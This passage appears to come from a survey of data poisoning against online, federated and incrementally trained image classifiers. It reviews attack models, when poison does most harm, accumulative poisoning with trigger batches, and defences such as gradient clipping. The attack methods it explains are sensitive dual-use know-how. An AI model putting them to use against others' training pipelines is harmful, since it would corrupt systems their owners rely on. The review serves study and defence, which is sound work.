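So far the attacker has used a fixed shift. Margiotta and colleagues also ask what shift an attacker would choose if large changes to the labels were penalized. Their attacker balances two penalties, one that grows with the student's distance from the target and another that grows with the square of the shift. A parameter C sets the relative weight of the second.

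In the long run d equals a, so with very large batches the attacker has to minimise (1 − a)² + Ca². The minimum is at

a = d = 1/(C + 1)

The paper derives this result from optimal control theory, which finds the best sequence of actions over time. The shift of 0.6 in the worked example is what an attacker would choose at C = 2/3. When the target reverses the labels, the student's long-run accuracy changes abruptly at C = 1, where d is exactly 0.5. An attacker who becomes slightly less cautious, moving C from just above 1 to just below it, can therefore take that accuracy from 100% to zero.

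With small batches, the attacker can do more damage at the same cost. For normally distributed inputs and batches of P images, Margiotta and colleagues show that a greedy attacker, who looks only one training step ahead, brings the average student to

d = 1/(C·P/(P + 2) + 1)

With C = 1, the greedy attacker raises d to 0.75 with batches of one image, about 0.55 with batches of ten and close to 0.5 with batches of 100. The average shift falls as the batches get smaller, from about 0.45 for batches of ten to 0.25 for single images. Under the simple recursion, a constant shift of 0.25 could never take d past 0.25. The greedy attacker reaches 0.75 because it varies the shift, using large ones for the images on which they move the student furthest. With ten images in a batch, it must use the same shift for all of them. If it can choose a separate shift for each image, d is 0.75 at C = 1 for any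 batch size.

An attacker that looks only one step ahead can do nearly as well as one that knows the whole future data stream, provided it gives that step the right weight. Margiotta and colleagues compared these "greedy" and "clairvoyant" attackers on the linear model, with batches of one image. The two chose similar shifts and moved the student along almost identical paths, though the greedy attacker's shifts were usually somewhat larger because it couldn't save effort for a better opportunity later. On average, it met the attack's objective slightly less well than the clairvoyant attacker, but better than a constant shift or a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error. The greedy attacker is still powerful, because it sees the student's current weights and each batch before training and can simulate the next step.

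### Tests on images

Margiotta and colleagues then tested greedy attacks on two pairs of classes, the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST and the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. They used four kinds of classifier:

- For MNIST, they trained a logistic regression, which is a simple linear classifier, on ten numbers summarising each image, and LeNet, a small convolutional network.
- For CIFAR-10, they used VGG11 and ResNet18, two larger networks already trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, and trained only the last layer during the attack.

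In each case, a separately trained teacher network of the same design supplied graded labels. Except for LeNet, which was run once per setting, the results are averages over ten streams of 100,000 batches each, measured over the last 1,000 steps.

All four classifiers behaved much like the linear model. The long-run distance d increased as the attack cost fell, and accuracy collapsed once the cost was below a critical value. Smaller batches made the attacks more effective. For the logistic regression on MNIST, the collapse came when d was about 0.5, as the theory predicts. VGG11 and ResNet18 departed from the formula at very high and very low attack costs. Their training included weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, so d stayed above zero even when the cost was too high for attacks to matter, and below one when the cost was almost zero.

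These experiments support the theory for two-class problems in which the attacker can alter every label. They are weaker evidence about networks that learn their own features during an attack, because only one of the four models, LeNet, did so.

### Beyond the linear model

Few attackers control every label in a batch, so Margiotta and colleagues also analyzed attackers who control only a share ρ of each batch. With large batches, the long-run distance d becomes 1/(C/ρ + 1), the same as if C were 1/ρ times as large. At C = 1, an attacker who controls a tenth of each batch gets d to about 0.09. Since d settles at ρ times the shift, this attacker would have to move the labels more than five times the distance to their targets to get d past 0.5. The paper's simulations allow shifts beyond the target, but flipping a class label can't move it past its target, so in this model randomly flipping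 10% of the labels never reverses the predictions.

That limit disappears if the attacker can also choose the images. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) studied linear and logistic regression with D parameters. When D is large, the gradient from a random honest example is almost at right angles to the direction the model needs to move, so each example helps only a little. An attacker can choose inputs whose gradients point exactly in the direction they want. Hoang concludes that label flips may be about √D times less harmful than poison with chosen inputs, and are therefore a poor measure of the worst case. The argument assumes that honest inputs are spread evenly in all directions and that the attacker has almost complete freedom over the poisoned ones. Real images satisfy neither condition exactly.

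In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculated upper bounds on the harm that small shares of poison can do. In their model, each arriving sample has a small fixed chance of being poison, and the attacker can watch the training and adapt. They limited how extreme a poisoned sample can be and bounded the long-run average loss of a two-class linear classifier. They tested the bounds with 1% to 5% poison on pairs of classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and none of the attacks they tried pushed the loss above them. The true worst-case loss could lie anywhere between the loss from the strongest of those attacks and the bound.

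The drift recursion also applies to regularisation-based learners, such as the linear ones that Hu and Duan analyse. For a single weight in these linear learners, r = u/(u + λ), where u measures how strongly the batch determines the weight and λ is the strength of the penalty on changing it. A stronger fixed penalty slows both the drift and the recovery but leaves the limit at a.

In an EWC-like version, the penalty grows as data accumulate. If batches are equally informative, r then falls roughly as 1/t, and d becomes the plain average of the shifts in all batches so far. If 10 batches out of 100 carry a shift of 0.6, d ends at about 0.06 wherever they fall in the stream. With a constant r of 0.02, the same ten batches would leave d at 0.11 if they came last and at 0.02 if they came first. The cumulative poison rate therefore predicts damage better for the EWC-like learner, and the recent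 per-batch rate predicts it better for the learner with constant r. In both, a shift in the same direction in a fixed proportion of batches does not average out, whereas poison that only adds scatter largely does.

Margiotta and colleagues simplify the problem to a single value of r by standardising the inputs. In a real network the loss is steep in some directions and almost flat in others, and each direction has its own rate. Halder and colleagues argue that poison has the most effect in the flat directions. The weights drift slowly there but end up far from the clean solution, and more of these directions start to matter as training continues. This could explain the unusual exponents in their language-model experiments, but the explanation relies on assumptions that they haven't established for real networks.

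Poisoned batches may disrupt accuracy more when training also changes a network's features. Hu and Duan poisoned 10 of 100 successive batches in two experiments. In the first, they trained only the final linear layer of a pretrained network on CIFAR-100, and accuracy stayed fairly stable. In the second, they trained a convolutional network from scratch on CIFAR-10, and accuracy was less stable. They attribute the difference to the first network's fixed features, which the poison couldn't alter, but the datasets and network designs also differed.

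Margiotta and colleagues' model also has no new classes. Its clean solution stays in one place, so d always measures distance from the same point. In class-incremental learning, the clean run moves in every round and loses some of what it learned earlier, so drift has no fixed reference point. The classifier is also far from a minimum whenever a new class arrives. By the first-order formula, poison can then raise the loss in proportion to its share of the batch, which makes small amounts more harmful than they would be to a classifier already near a minimum.

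## When in the data stream does poison do most harm?

In the linear drift model, late poison does more harm than early poison if the learning rate is constant, but position makes no difference if the rate falls as 1/t. An attacker who can alter only a few samples therefore needs to know how the learning rate changes over time.

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) treats the choice of which positions in the stream to poison as an optimisation problem. The learner is a two-class linear classifier that passes through the data once and takes one gradient step on each sample as it arrives, so an update round is a single sample. Order matters because the learner calculates each gradient at its current weights. If an attacker changes sample 50, the weights after step 50 change, which alters the gradient at step 51 and every later weight vector.

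### Two aims for the attacker

The attacker may alter at most K of the T samples in the stream. Wang and Chaudhuri consider two aims, where f(w) is the test error of a classifier with weights w:

- In the semi-online setting, the attacker maximises f(w_T), the error of the final classifier. This fits an owner who trains on a stream and then releases the result.
- In the fully-online setting, the attacker maximises Σ f(w_t), the error summed over all rounds. This fits a classifier that people use while it is still learning.

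The attacker knows the learning algorithm, its settings and the entire stream in advance, including the order of the samples. The learner's only protection is to force every feature value into the range from −1 to 1.

Test error changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Wang and Chaudhuri replace it with a smooth loss on 200 held-out samples. An attacker who maximises that loss can get stuck at a classifier that gives every sample the same label. To avoid this, the attacker reverses the held-out labels and alters the stream so that the classifier fits the reversed labels.

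### How a change travels forward

The effect of sample i on the final classifier follows from the chain rule. If F is the attacker's smooth objective and x_i is the sample's list of numbers, then

∂F/∂x_i = (∂F/∂w_T) (∂w_T/∂w_{T−1}) ⋯ (∂w_{i+2}/∂w_{i+1}) (∂w_{i+1}/∂x_i)

The factor on the far right is the sample's immediate effect on the weights. Each factor in the middle describes how one later update passes that change on, and the factor on the left converts the final change in the weights into a change in the objective. Neighbouring samples share most of these factors, so the attacker can compute the gradients for all T samples in one backward sweep from the end of the stream.

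For logistic regression, the middle factors usually shrink the change. Regularisation pulls all the weights towards zero, and each new sample corrects the weights along its direction, most strongly when the predicted probability is near 0.5. Both effects are proportional to the learning rate η_t. A sample's influence on the final classifier therefore depends on the learning rate when it arrives and on how much later updates shrink its effect.

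Wang and Chaudhuri compared three learning-rate schedules. For MNIST, with 400 samples in the stream, the rate was constant at 0.005, decayed slowly as 0.1/√t, or decayed fast as 0.25/t. The following table roughly illustrates the difference. It assumes that all samples have gradients of the same length and that each later update shrinks a sample's effect by a fraction 2η_t, where η_t is the learning rate at update t and the 2 is an invented value.

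| Position in the stream | Constant | Slow decay | Fast decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 23 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Influence on the final weights, relative to the last sample*

With the constant and slow schedules, later updates remove nearly all the effect of an early sample, so the attacker should wait. With fast decay, the first step is 400 times as long as the last, and the later steps are too short to undo it. The first ten samples account for 45% of the total step length under fast decay, 13% under slow decay and 2.5% at a constant rate. The fast-decay result depends on the invented value for how much each update shrinks earlier effects. If they shrank by more than 4η_t, late samples would have the most influence under fast decay too.

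Early samples are more useful for the fully-online aim because they can affect more classifiers. With the constant schedule in this illustration, the first sample's influence summed over all rounds is 98 times that of the last sample, which affects only one classifier. Sample 200 still has 87 times the last sample's influence, so an attacker gives up little influence by spreading poison over the first half of the stream.

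### Three ways to choose positions

The attacker can't try all of the roughly 2 × 10⁵⁵ ways to choose 40 samples out of 400, so Wang and Chaudhuri propose three shortcuts.

The incremental attack calculates the gradient for every sample, alters the one with the largest gradient by a small step, and repeats until it has altered K different samples or stopped making progress. It can get stuck at a solution that no single small step improves. The interval attack alters K consecutive samples, trying different starting points and keeping the best one. It is faster, but it mostly affects the classifiers that come soon after the interval.

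The teach-and-reinforce attack is designed for the fully-online aim. It uses a share α of the budget on the first samples to teach the classifier the wrong rule, and spaces the rest evenly through the stream to stop clean data from correcting the classifier. The attacker tries α = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and keeps the best value.

### What the experiments found

Wang and Chaudhuri tested the attacks on four two-class problems: the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, sandals and boots from FashionMNIST, spam and ordinary emails, and an artificial two-dimensional dataset. They compressed each image to 50 numbers by random projection. The learner started from weights trained on separate clean data, and its accuracy on the clean stream was above 90% in every case. They averaged the results over eight runs.

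Wang and Chaudhuri compared their three new attacks with two simpler ones. In the first, the attacker ignored the order of the stream, crafted poison with the method that Biggio and colleagues had used against support vector machines, and inserted it at random positions. In the second, the attacker flipped the labels of K samples at the start, at the end or at random, and Wang and Chaudhuri reported whichever worked best. In their plots of test accuracy against the share of altered samples, neither simpler attack lowered accuracy as much as the best of the new ones. The new attacks were highly effective on every dataset except the artificial one. The incremental and interval attacks were generally the strongest against the final classifier, and teach-and-reinforce was the strongest against the whole sequence.

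When the aim was to harm only the final classifier, the incremental and interval attacks mostly altered samples near the end of the stream under the constant and slow-decay schedules, and near the start under fast decay. When it was to harm every classifier, the interval attack mostly altered samples near the start under all three schedules. The incremental attack did the same on the emails and the artificial data, but on the two image datasets it spread its changes more widely under the constant and slow-decay schedules.

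All three attacks did more damage under fast decay than under the other learning-rate schedules. Wang and Chaudhuri attribute this to the classifier's heavy dependence on a few early samples under fast decay. This is plausible, but on MNIST the first step under fast decay was also 50 times as long as a step at the constant rate, and a large initial rate might by itself make a learner vulnerable.

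They also found the semi-online setting more vulnerable, and suggest that the final classifier again depends on relatively few samples. Part of the difference comes from how they define the attacker's aim in each setting. A poisoned sample can't affect earlier classifiers, so an attacker who wants to raise error in every round has to poison early and then sustain the damage. In the semi-online setting, the attacker cares only about the last round and can use the whole budget where it most affects the final classifier.

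These results suggest that if a classifier has longer update rounds and its owner restarts a fast-decaying schedule in each one, the first samples of each round could have an outsized effect. Shuffling the samples and passing over them several times would make this much harder for an attacker to exploit.

### An attacker who cannot see the future

Few attackers know which samples will arrive next. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, study an attacker who sees each sample only when it arrives, alters it and passes it to the learner. They treat the attack as a stochastic optimal control problem, which involves steering a system that is partly subject to chance.

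The state of the system is the learner's current weights θ_t together with the clean sample z_t that has just arrived. The attacker's action is the altered sample a_t. The learner then updates its weights on a_t, and the next clean sample arrives at random from a distribution P that the attacker doesn't know. Each round has a cost

g = λ × (distance from the attacker's goal) + (size of the alteration)

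where λ sets how much the attacker values the goal. The attacker tries to minimise the expected total of γᵗg over all rounds. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, a cost in round 300 counts only about 5% as much as the same cost in round 0.

Zhang and colleagues tested two ways to choose the alterations. The planning attacker estimates P from the samples seen so far, uses that estimate to simulate future samples, and computes the best sequence of alterations for the next h rounds. It carries out only the first alteration, then plans again when the next sample arrives. The reinforcement-learning attacker trains a neural network, before the attack begins, to choose an alteration from the current weights and sample. It needs to see the learner's weights but doesn't need a formula for the update rule.

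They compared both with a clairvoyant attacker who knows every future sample, and with a greedy attacker who minimises only the current round's cost. The first test used a clustering algorithm with two cluster centres on a line. The attacker tried to push the centres apart while clean data pulled them together.

| Attacker | Total cost (lower is better for the attacker) |
|---|---|
| None | 3,643 |
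| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Planning | 1,265 |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 |

The planning and reinforcement-learning attackers came within 1% of the clairvoyant one. Zhang and colleagues then ran ten tests on real datasets, five with logistic regression and five with clustering. Both groups included the MNIST digits 1 and 7. The planning attacker matched the clairvoyant one in the seven tests where it looked 80 rounds ahead. In the other three, limited computing time restricted it to 20 rounds, and the reinforcement-learning attacker outperformed it.

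The two successful attackers made large alterations early on to move the learner quickly towards the goal, then smaller ones to hold it there. In several of the logistic regression tests, their total cost was higher than that of no attack for about the first 50 rounds, then fell below it. The large early alterations agree with Wang and Chaudhuri's fully-online results. In both studies the attacker benefits from harm in every round, which favours starting early, and here the discount γ favours it further.

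Margiotta and colleagues' greedy attacker nearly matched a clairvoyant one, but it used a carefully chosen weight for the next step. Zhang and colleagues' greedy attacker counted only the immediate benefit. With a learning rate of 0.01, a single step achieves too little to justify a large alteration.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that if the attacker's estimate differs from P by ε in total, not knowing P adds at most γCε/(1 − γ)² to the attacker's cost, where C is the highest possible cost in one round. With γ = 0.99 this bound is 9,900Cε, but the total cost can't exceed 100C anyway, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 1%. The experiments are better evidence that the attacker needs little knowledge of the future. But they measure the attacker's cost, and the goal in the logistic regression tests was a randomly chosen set of weights, so they don't show how far test error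 would rise.

### Timing in deep networks

Neither of these studies attacked a neural network, and both gave the attacker access to the learner's weights. No published experiment seems to have injected the same amount of poison at different update rounds of a deep image classifier and compared the resulting error gaps. The closest evidence comes from federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a shared network on their own data and a server averages the results after each round.

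In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST for 200 rounds. Five of the 50 participants maliciously relabelled one class as another, such as dogs as cats. When they poisoned only the first 75 rounds, the network recognised fewer images of the relabelled class during the attack. It usually recovered soon afterwards, though a few CIFAR-10 runs took an extra 50 to 100 rounds, and its final accuracy on that class almost always matched that of a network trained without poison.

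When the poisoning started at round 75 and continued to the end, the result depended mainly on the last few rounds. The network recognised 57.5% of dogs in the CIFAR-10 runs where at least one malicious participant took part in the final round, and 73.1% in the runs where none did. The average difference across three pairs of classes was 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 24 on FashionMNIST. This resembles the constant-rate drift model, but honest participants kept training on images of the same classes in every round, which probably made recovery easier than it would be for a classifier that no longer sees its old data.

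A backdoor attack can be less effective if it starts too late. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) reports a test on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network in which poisoning began at different points between rounds 1 and 450 and continued to the end. The attack worked best when poisoning began between rounds 100 and 200, when the network was close to fully trained. Later starts may have left too little time for the network to learn the trigger. They also meant fewer poisoned rounds, so the test doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of the amount of poison.

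Early interference can leave lasting damage even if no sample is altered. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) show that batch order affects the result of a series of gradient steps through terms proportional to η², where η is the learning rate, but not through terms proportional to η. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and reordered the batches only in the tenth epoch, using random order in all the others. In one ordering, they sorted the batches from low to high loss, and performance was still 3% lower at epoch 100. The attacker has to control the software or hardware that feeds data to the network, rather than supply images.

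Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, tested an attack on the very start of training. They chose up to 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training images to come first, aiming to make some units of a small network output zero and stop learning. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04% with 100 chosen images first and 95.93% without. Each figure comes from one run, and putting 50 chosen images first did less damage than putting 20 first, so part of this small gap could be chance. In their experiments, adding new images lowered accuracy much more than reordering existing ones. When they added 200 synthetic images labelled as a single digit and shuffled the training set, accuracy after five epochs fell to about 86–88% for most choices of digit.

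Research on language models suggests that the influence of training data need not rise or fall steadily over training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much each batch affected the final loss of a 410-million-parameter model, using a product of later updates much like Wang and Chaudhuri's chain rule. Influence was high very briefly at the start, low for a long period, and then rose again towards the end. The analysis also shows that an early example loses influence if similar examples arrive later. The harm a poisoned image does may therefore depend as much on how many similar clean images follow it as on its position in the stream.

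Timing matters less to an attacker who can poison a fixed proportion of all rounds. Hu and Duan prove that if such an attacker shifts the data consistently, then in some cases no regularisation-based learner can be guaranteed to approach the best solution, even when the clean data never change. The learner can't tell the shift from a genuine change in the data. If the attacker poisons only a limited number of rounds, a learner that checks for suspicious updates can still converge as the stream grows, however large the alterations are.

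## Can damage build up while test accuracy looks normal?

Two networks with the same test accuracy can react very differently to the same new batch, because accuracy depends on their current predictions while the effect of an update depends on their gradients. Pang and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this, called accumulative poisoning. In its first stage, the accumulative phase, the attacker slightly alters a series of batches. Accuracy stays within a tolerated range while the network becomes increasingly sensitive to one later batch, the trigger batch. A single gradient step on that batch then makes accuracy fall. Unlike a backdoor, the attack needs no altered images at test time.

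In the linear drift model, accuracy also stayed normal before falling suddenly, but the batch that finally changed the predictions moved the weights less than earlier batches had. In accumulative poisoning, the last batch does unusual harm because the attacker has prepared the weights for it.

### Turning a later batch against the network

As with any gradient step, the trigger changes the loss on held-out clean images by about −η h·g, where g and h are the gradients on the batch and on those images. An ordinary poisoner alters only the batch to make h·g negative. Pang and colleagues' attacker also changes the weights at which the learner will calculate both gradients. The goal is to

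minimise ∇L(V; θ′) · ∇L(B; θ′), subject to L(V; θ′) ≤ L(V; θ) + γ

Here V is a set of validation images, B is the trigger batch, and γ is the extra loss the attacker will accept. The weights at the end of the accumulative phase are θ′, and the weights clean training would have produced by then are θ. During this phase, the attacker keeps the loss low while making the two gradients oppose each other as strongly as possible.

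The attacker adjusts the images in each incoming batch so that their gradient points partly along the gradient of the unaltered batch, which preserves accuracy, and partly in the direction in which h·g rises fastest. The learner steps against the gradient, so its step lowers h·g. The setting λ controls how much weight the second direction gets.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, both gradients have length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5. Then h·g is 2, and a step on the batch lowers the validation loss by about 0.2. If the attacker turns the cosine to −0.5 and stretches both gradients to length 5, h·g becomes −12.5 and the same step raises the loss by about 1.25. The validation loss just before the step could be identical in the two cases. (The estimate is rough for changes this large.)

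The trigger batch can consist entirely of clean images, but to a first approximation it can't be any clean batch chosen at random. Averaged over all possible clean batches, g roughly equals h, and the product of h with itself is never negative. The attacker therefore has to make the gradient of one particular batch oppose the rest, which requires knowing that batch in advance.

### When the attacker alters images

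Pang and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment, with very different results. In the first, they simulated online learning and altered images. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images for 40 epochs, reaching 83.38% accuracy. Each update round was then one gradient step on a new batch of 100 images. They limited how much the attacker could change each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and stopped the accumulative phase if accuracy fell below about 80%.

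| Trigger batch | Single-step drop without preparation | After the accumulative phase, fixed trigger | After the accumulative phase, trigger refined throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none (gain of 0.7 points) | 4.0 points | not applicable |
| Pixels changed by up to 8/255 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Up to 16/255 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| Up to 0.1 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |

In these runs, accuracy was between 80.0% and 81.4% just before the trigger, so the network had already lost two or three percentage points. The preparation clearly made the trigger more harmful, but accuracy was still about 70% in the worst result in the table.

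Pang and colleagues increased the largest drop to 12.0 points by raising the optimiser's momentum from 0.9 to 1.1 during the accumulative phase. Momentum carries part of each step over into the next, and a value above 1 makes old steps grow instead of fading. Momentum is set in the owner's training program, so someone who only supplies images can't change it.

The attack was weaker when the attacker controlled less of each batch. With a fixed poisoned trigger, the drop in accuracy shrank from 6.7 points when every image was poisoned to about 2 points when 10% of each batch was. Some poisoned triggers caused at least as large a drop without any preparation. When the attacker also refined the trigger throughout, the drop shrank from 12.0 to 6.2 points. It didn't shrink steadily, and the largest drop, 12.4 points, came at a poison rate of 60%. In five of the ten runs with a refined trigger,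 accuracy was already below 80% before the trigger, so some of these attacks weren't especially well hidden.

### When the attacker alters gradients

The figure usually quoted from the paper is a fall in accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66% in one step. It comes from the second kind of experiment, which simulated federated learning and in which the attacker altered gradients, not images. Participants in federated learning send the server updates instead of images, so a malicious participant can send updates that it did not compute from any image. The ordinary attack that Pang and colleagues plot beside it, which lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, also belongs to this experiment. The larger fall is easy to mistake for a result about images because the paper's introduction gives it while discussing poisoned data batches in general. Zhao and colleagues' survey also describes the attack as far more destructive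 than traditional poisoning without separating the two experiments.

In that run, the network took 20,000 clean steps and then 1,000 steps on altered gradients, with gradient length capped at 10. The trigger was a clean batch. Pang and colleagues give a cumulative poison rate of 4.76% for two poisoned epochs after 40 clean ones. In this run, that rate is therefore a share of gradient updates rather than of images.

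The trigger did more damage after longer preparation. At λ = 0.02, accuracy after a clean trigger was 84.1% with 50 accumulative steps of preparation, 77.7% with 100, 63.0% with 200 and 41.7% with 500. Poisoned triggers were more harmful after the same preparation, cutting accuracy to 34.4% with 200 steps and 15.6% with 500.

Training longer on clean data before the attack gave only partial protection. The weakest attack (λ = 0.01, without a cap on the gradients) left accuracy at 80.35% after 100 clean epochs, compared with 33.84% after the original 40. At λ = 0.02, accuracy still fell to 25.45% after 100 clean epochs.

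On MNIST, Pang and colleagues trained for ten clean epochs, then ran the accumulative phase for 200 steps, a third of an epoch. Accuracy after the trigger was 22.49%. It isn't clear which kind of attack this was, because they discuss the result with the federated experiments and test it with gradient clipping, but also report a pixel-change limit of 16/255.

An attacker who can only inject images is much weaker than one who can inject gradients, because images can't produce every possible gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, while even a small network can have more than a million weights. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) compared the two using an attacker who knew the current weights and crafted new poison at every step, first as gradients and then as images designed to imitate them.

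When 1% of each batch consisted of malicious gradients, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing. With 1% poisoned images, the most effective attack made three out of four runs collapse under plain gradient descent. None collapsed under Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, but training slowed. The attack was also weaker when the images had to stay close to real photographs. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to keep accuracy normal, so their results show how much harm poisoned images can do but don't establish whether that harm can stay hidden.

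### Gradient clipping and anomaly detection

Gradient clipping, which caps the length of each gradient, is a simple way to limit the harm from one step. Pang and colleagues tested several caps in their federated simulation.

| Attack | No clipping | Limit 10 | Limit 1 | Limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One poisoned gradient, scaled up 50 times | 10.2% | 72.1% | 83.1% | 83.7% |
| Accumulative phase and clean trigger, λ = 0.02 | 21.7% | 27.7% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
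| Accumulative phase and clean trigger, λ = 0.08 | 11.2% | 21.2% | 61.9% | 76.6% |

*Accuracy after the trigger step on CIFAR-10*

Without clipping, the attacker does not need an accumulative phase, because one sufficiently large gradient destroys the network. The phase becomes useful when clipping prevents such a large step. A clipping limit of 1 completely stops the ordinary attack but not the accumulative one, whose many small updates stay under the limit. A limit of 0.1 prevents most of the damage on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, where the limit applied to each component of the gradient instead of its overall length, a limit of 0.1 still left accuracy at only 51.3% after the accumulative attack.

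Tight clipping shortens useful steps as well as harmful ones. Pang and colleagues trained networks for 40 epochs with clipping limits between 1 and 0.01 and found that clipping slowed the networks' progress. This matters most when a classifier still has a lot to learn, for example because new classes keep arriving.

Pang and colleagues also tested anomaly detection on the altered images, using four scores that measure how unusual an image's internal representation is compared with those of ordinary training images. Images from the accumulative phase scored as less unusual than ordinary poison with pixel changes of the same size. But this test only compares two kinds of poison, and they don't report how many poisoned images a detector would catch at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

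### A later test with images

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, repeated the image attack with the same network design and found much larger drops in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 75.7% during the accumulative phase and to 50.4% after the trigger. The attack was much less secret, though, because anyone watching test accuracy would have seen the ten-point fall before the trigger arrived. The attacker sent the trigger once the training loss had risen past a set threshold, which took a single poisoned batch on CIFAR-10.

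The pattern was similar on two other datasets. Accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.4% and then 70.4% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and from 59.0% to 42.9% and then 32.6% on CIFAR-100. Another CIFAR-10 experiment in the paper came closer to the hidden collapse that Pang and colleagues describe, with accuracy falling from 81.4% before the trigger to 51.3% after it. Altered images can therefore cause a larger single-step drop than the original 3 to 12 points, but how large the drop is and how visible the preparation is both vary a lot between experiments. Zhu and colleagues don't explain why their drops were so much larger.

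The gradient version was also tested for 500 accumulative steps, and other networks were trained on clean data for the same number of steps, so the difference in error between the two can be tracked over time.

| Accumulative steps | Error gap, ordinary training | Error gap, with gradient clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 points | −0.5 points |
| 100 | 13.9 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 15.2 | 2.4 |
| 300 | 14.5 | 3.7 |
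| 400 | 14.5 | 5.3 |
| 500 | 14.6 | 6.5 |

With ordinary training, the damage was obvious by step 100. Clipping slowed the damage but also made it harder to notice. An alarm set to go off when accuracy fell to 80% would not have triggered by step 400, when accuracy was 80.15% and the error gap was already more than five points.

Against the image attack on CIFAR-10, clipping reduced the accuracy drop at the trigger from 25.3 points to 4.6. It did not noticeably reduce accuracy on clean data in this experiment. After 100 clean batches, the clipped network had 86.2% accuracy and the unclipped one 84.4%, because the smaller steps disturbed an already trained network less. The unclipped network's fall from 86.3% to 84.4% without poison also suggests that some of the two or three points that Pang and colleagues' networks lost before the trigger may have been ordinary fluctuation.

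Zhu and colleagues' defence compares the current network with an older saved version. An attacker who optimises an image against the current weights doesn't usually consider its effect on the older version, so the two versions' responses tend to differ more on poisoned images than on clean ones. If the difference for an image exceeds a threshold, the defence adjusts the pixels to lower the image's loss until the difference is small enough. This reduced the drop at the trigger to 3.8 points and left final accuracy at 77.3%, compared with 75.1% for clipping.

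That is a small advantage for a method that took 0.32 seconds per batch, compared with 0.025 for clipping and 0.021 for ordinary training. In a test with only clean CIFAR-10 images, the threshold condition was met 28% of the time, so the defence often flags harmless images. It did limit an attacker who knew about it. When the attacker also tried to keep the two versions in agreement, the drop at the trigger shrank from 30.0 points to as little as 5.4, even on an undefended network. Neither defence prevented all the damage, and the best-defended network finished nine points below where it started.

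### What the attacker must know and control

The attacker needs the current weights to calculate how each altered batch will change h·g. Access to them is a reasonable assumption in federated learning, where the server sends the network to its participants, but it is much less realistic for a classifier that its owner trains privately. Zhu and colleagues relaxed the assumption slightly by crafting poison on versions of the network saved 10, 20 or 30 epochs into training. With their defence active, the trigger caused drops of 2.8 to 3.5 points, compared with 3.8 when the attacker had the current weights. An out-of-date copy was nearly as useful, but few outsiders would have even that. Zhu and colleagues didn't report the same test without the defence.

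Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, similarly argue that earlier work exaggerated the risk to classifiers that update themselves on unlabelled images while in use. Earlier studies, they say, let attackers read the constantly changing weights, see other users' images or control the whole stream. Under stricter rules, the classifiers were more robust than those studies suggested. However, an attacker who knew only the initial weights could keep a substitute network up to date by training it on the real network's outputs for the attacker's own queries. Poison crafted on the substitute worked about as well as poison crafted on the real weights. Keeping the current weights secret may therefore protect the classifier less than it seems to, at least if the original network is public and users can see detailed outputs.

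Bose and colleagues give a different reason for assuming a fully informed attacker. Their upper bounds have to hold for any attacker, including the best-informed one. But the bounds don't cover deep networks, so they don't rule out accumulative poisoning in those networks.

The batches are probably harder to control for an attacker who supplies images. Most of Pang and colleagues' image experiments let the attacker alter every image in every batch, and the results were much weaker when only 10% were altered. In the federated version, an attacker who controls only some participants can choose their gradients to cancel out the honest ones and produce the desired total, although this is much harder if the server caps each participant's contribution separately. An attacker who supplies images has no equally direct way to cancel out the honest gradients.

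It is also difficult for the attacker to know the trigger batch in advance. The attacker could supply all 100 of its images, but they would need to reach the network together and at the right moment. An owner who collects thousands of images, shuffles them and trains on them for several epochs would spread the trigger images across many steps. Pang and colleagues don't report what happens if a different clean batch arrives instead of the trigger, so it isn't clear how precisely the attacker has to predict the stream.

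An owner who regularly saves the weights and tests each new version before using it could replace the collapsed network with an earlier version. That would restore accuracy, but a version saved late in the accumulative phase may be almost as sensitive to the same trigger.

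## How far does one poisoned update reach into earlier and later classes?

Accumulative poisoning needs control over many batches and detailed knowledge of the network. Pawlak and colleagues asked how much harm an attacker can do without either. In their scenario, an owner trains a classifier in stages on images from several providers, one of whom is malicious. The malicious provider can alter the images for one task (here, an update round that introduces new classes), but can't see the network or the data for any other round, and doesn't know when the owner will use the images. Most earlier attacks on incremental learners relied on access to the model or to several rounds, typically to optimise the poison to cause forgetting.

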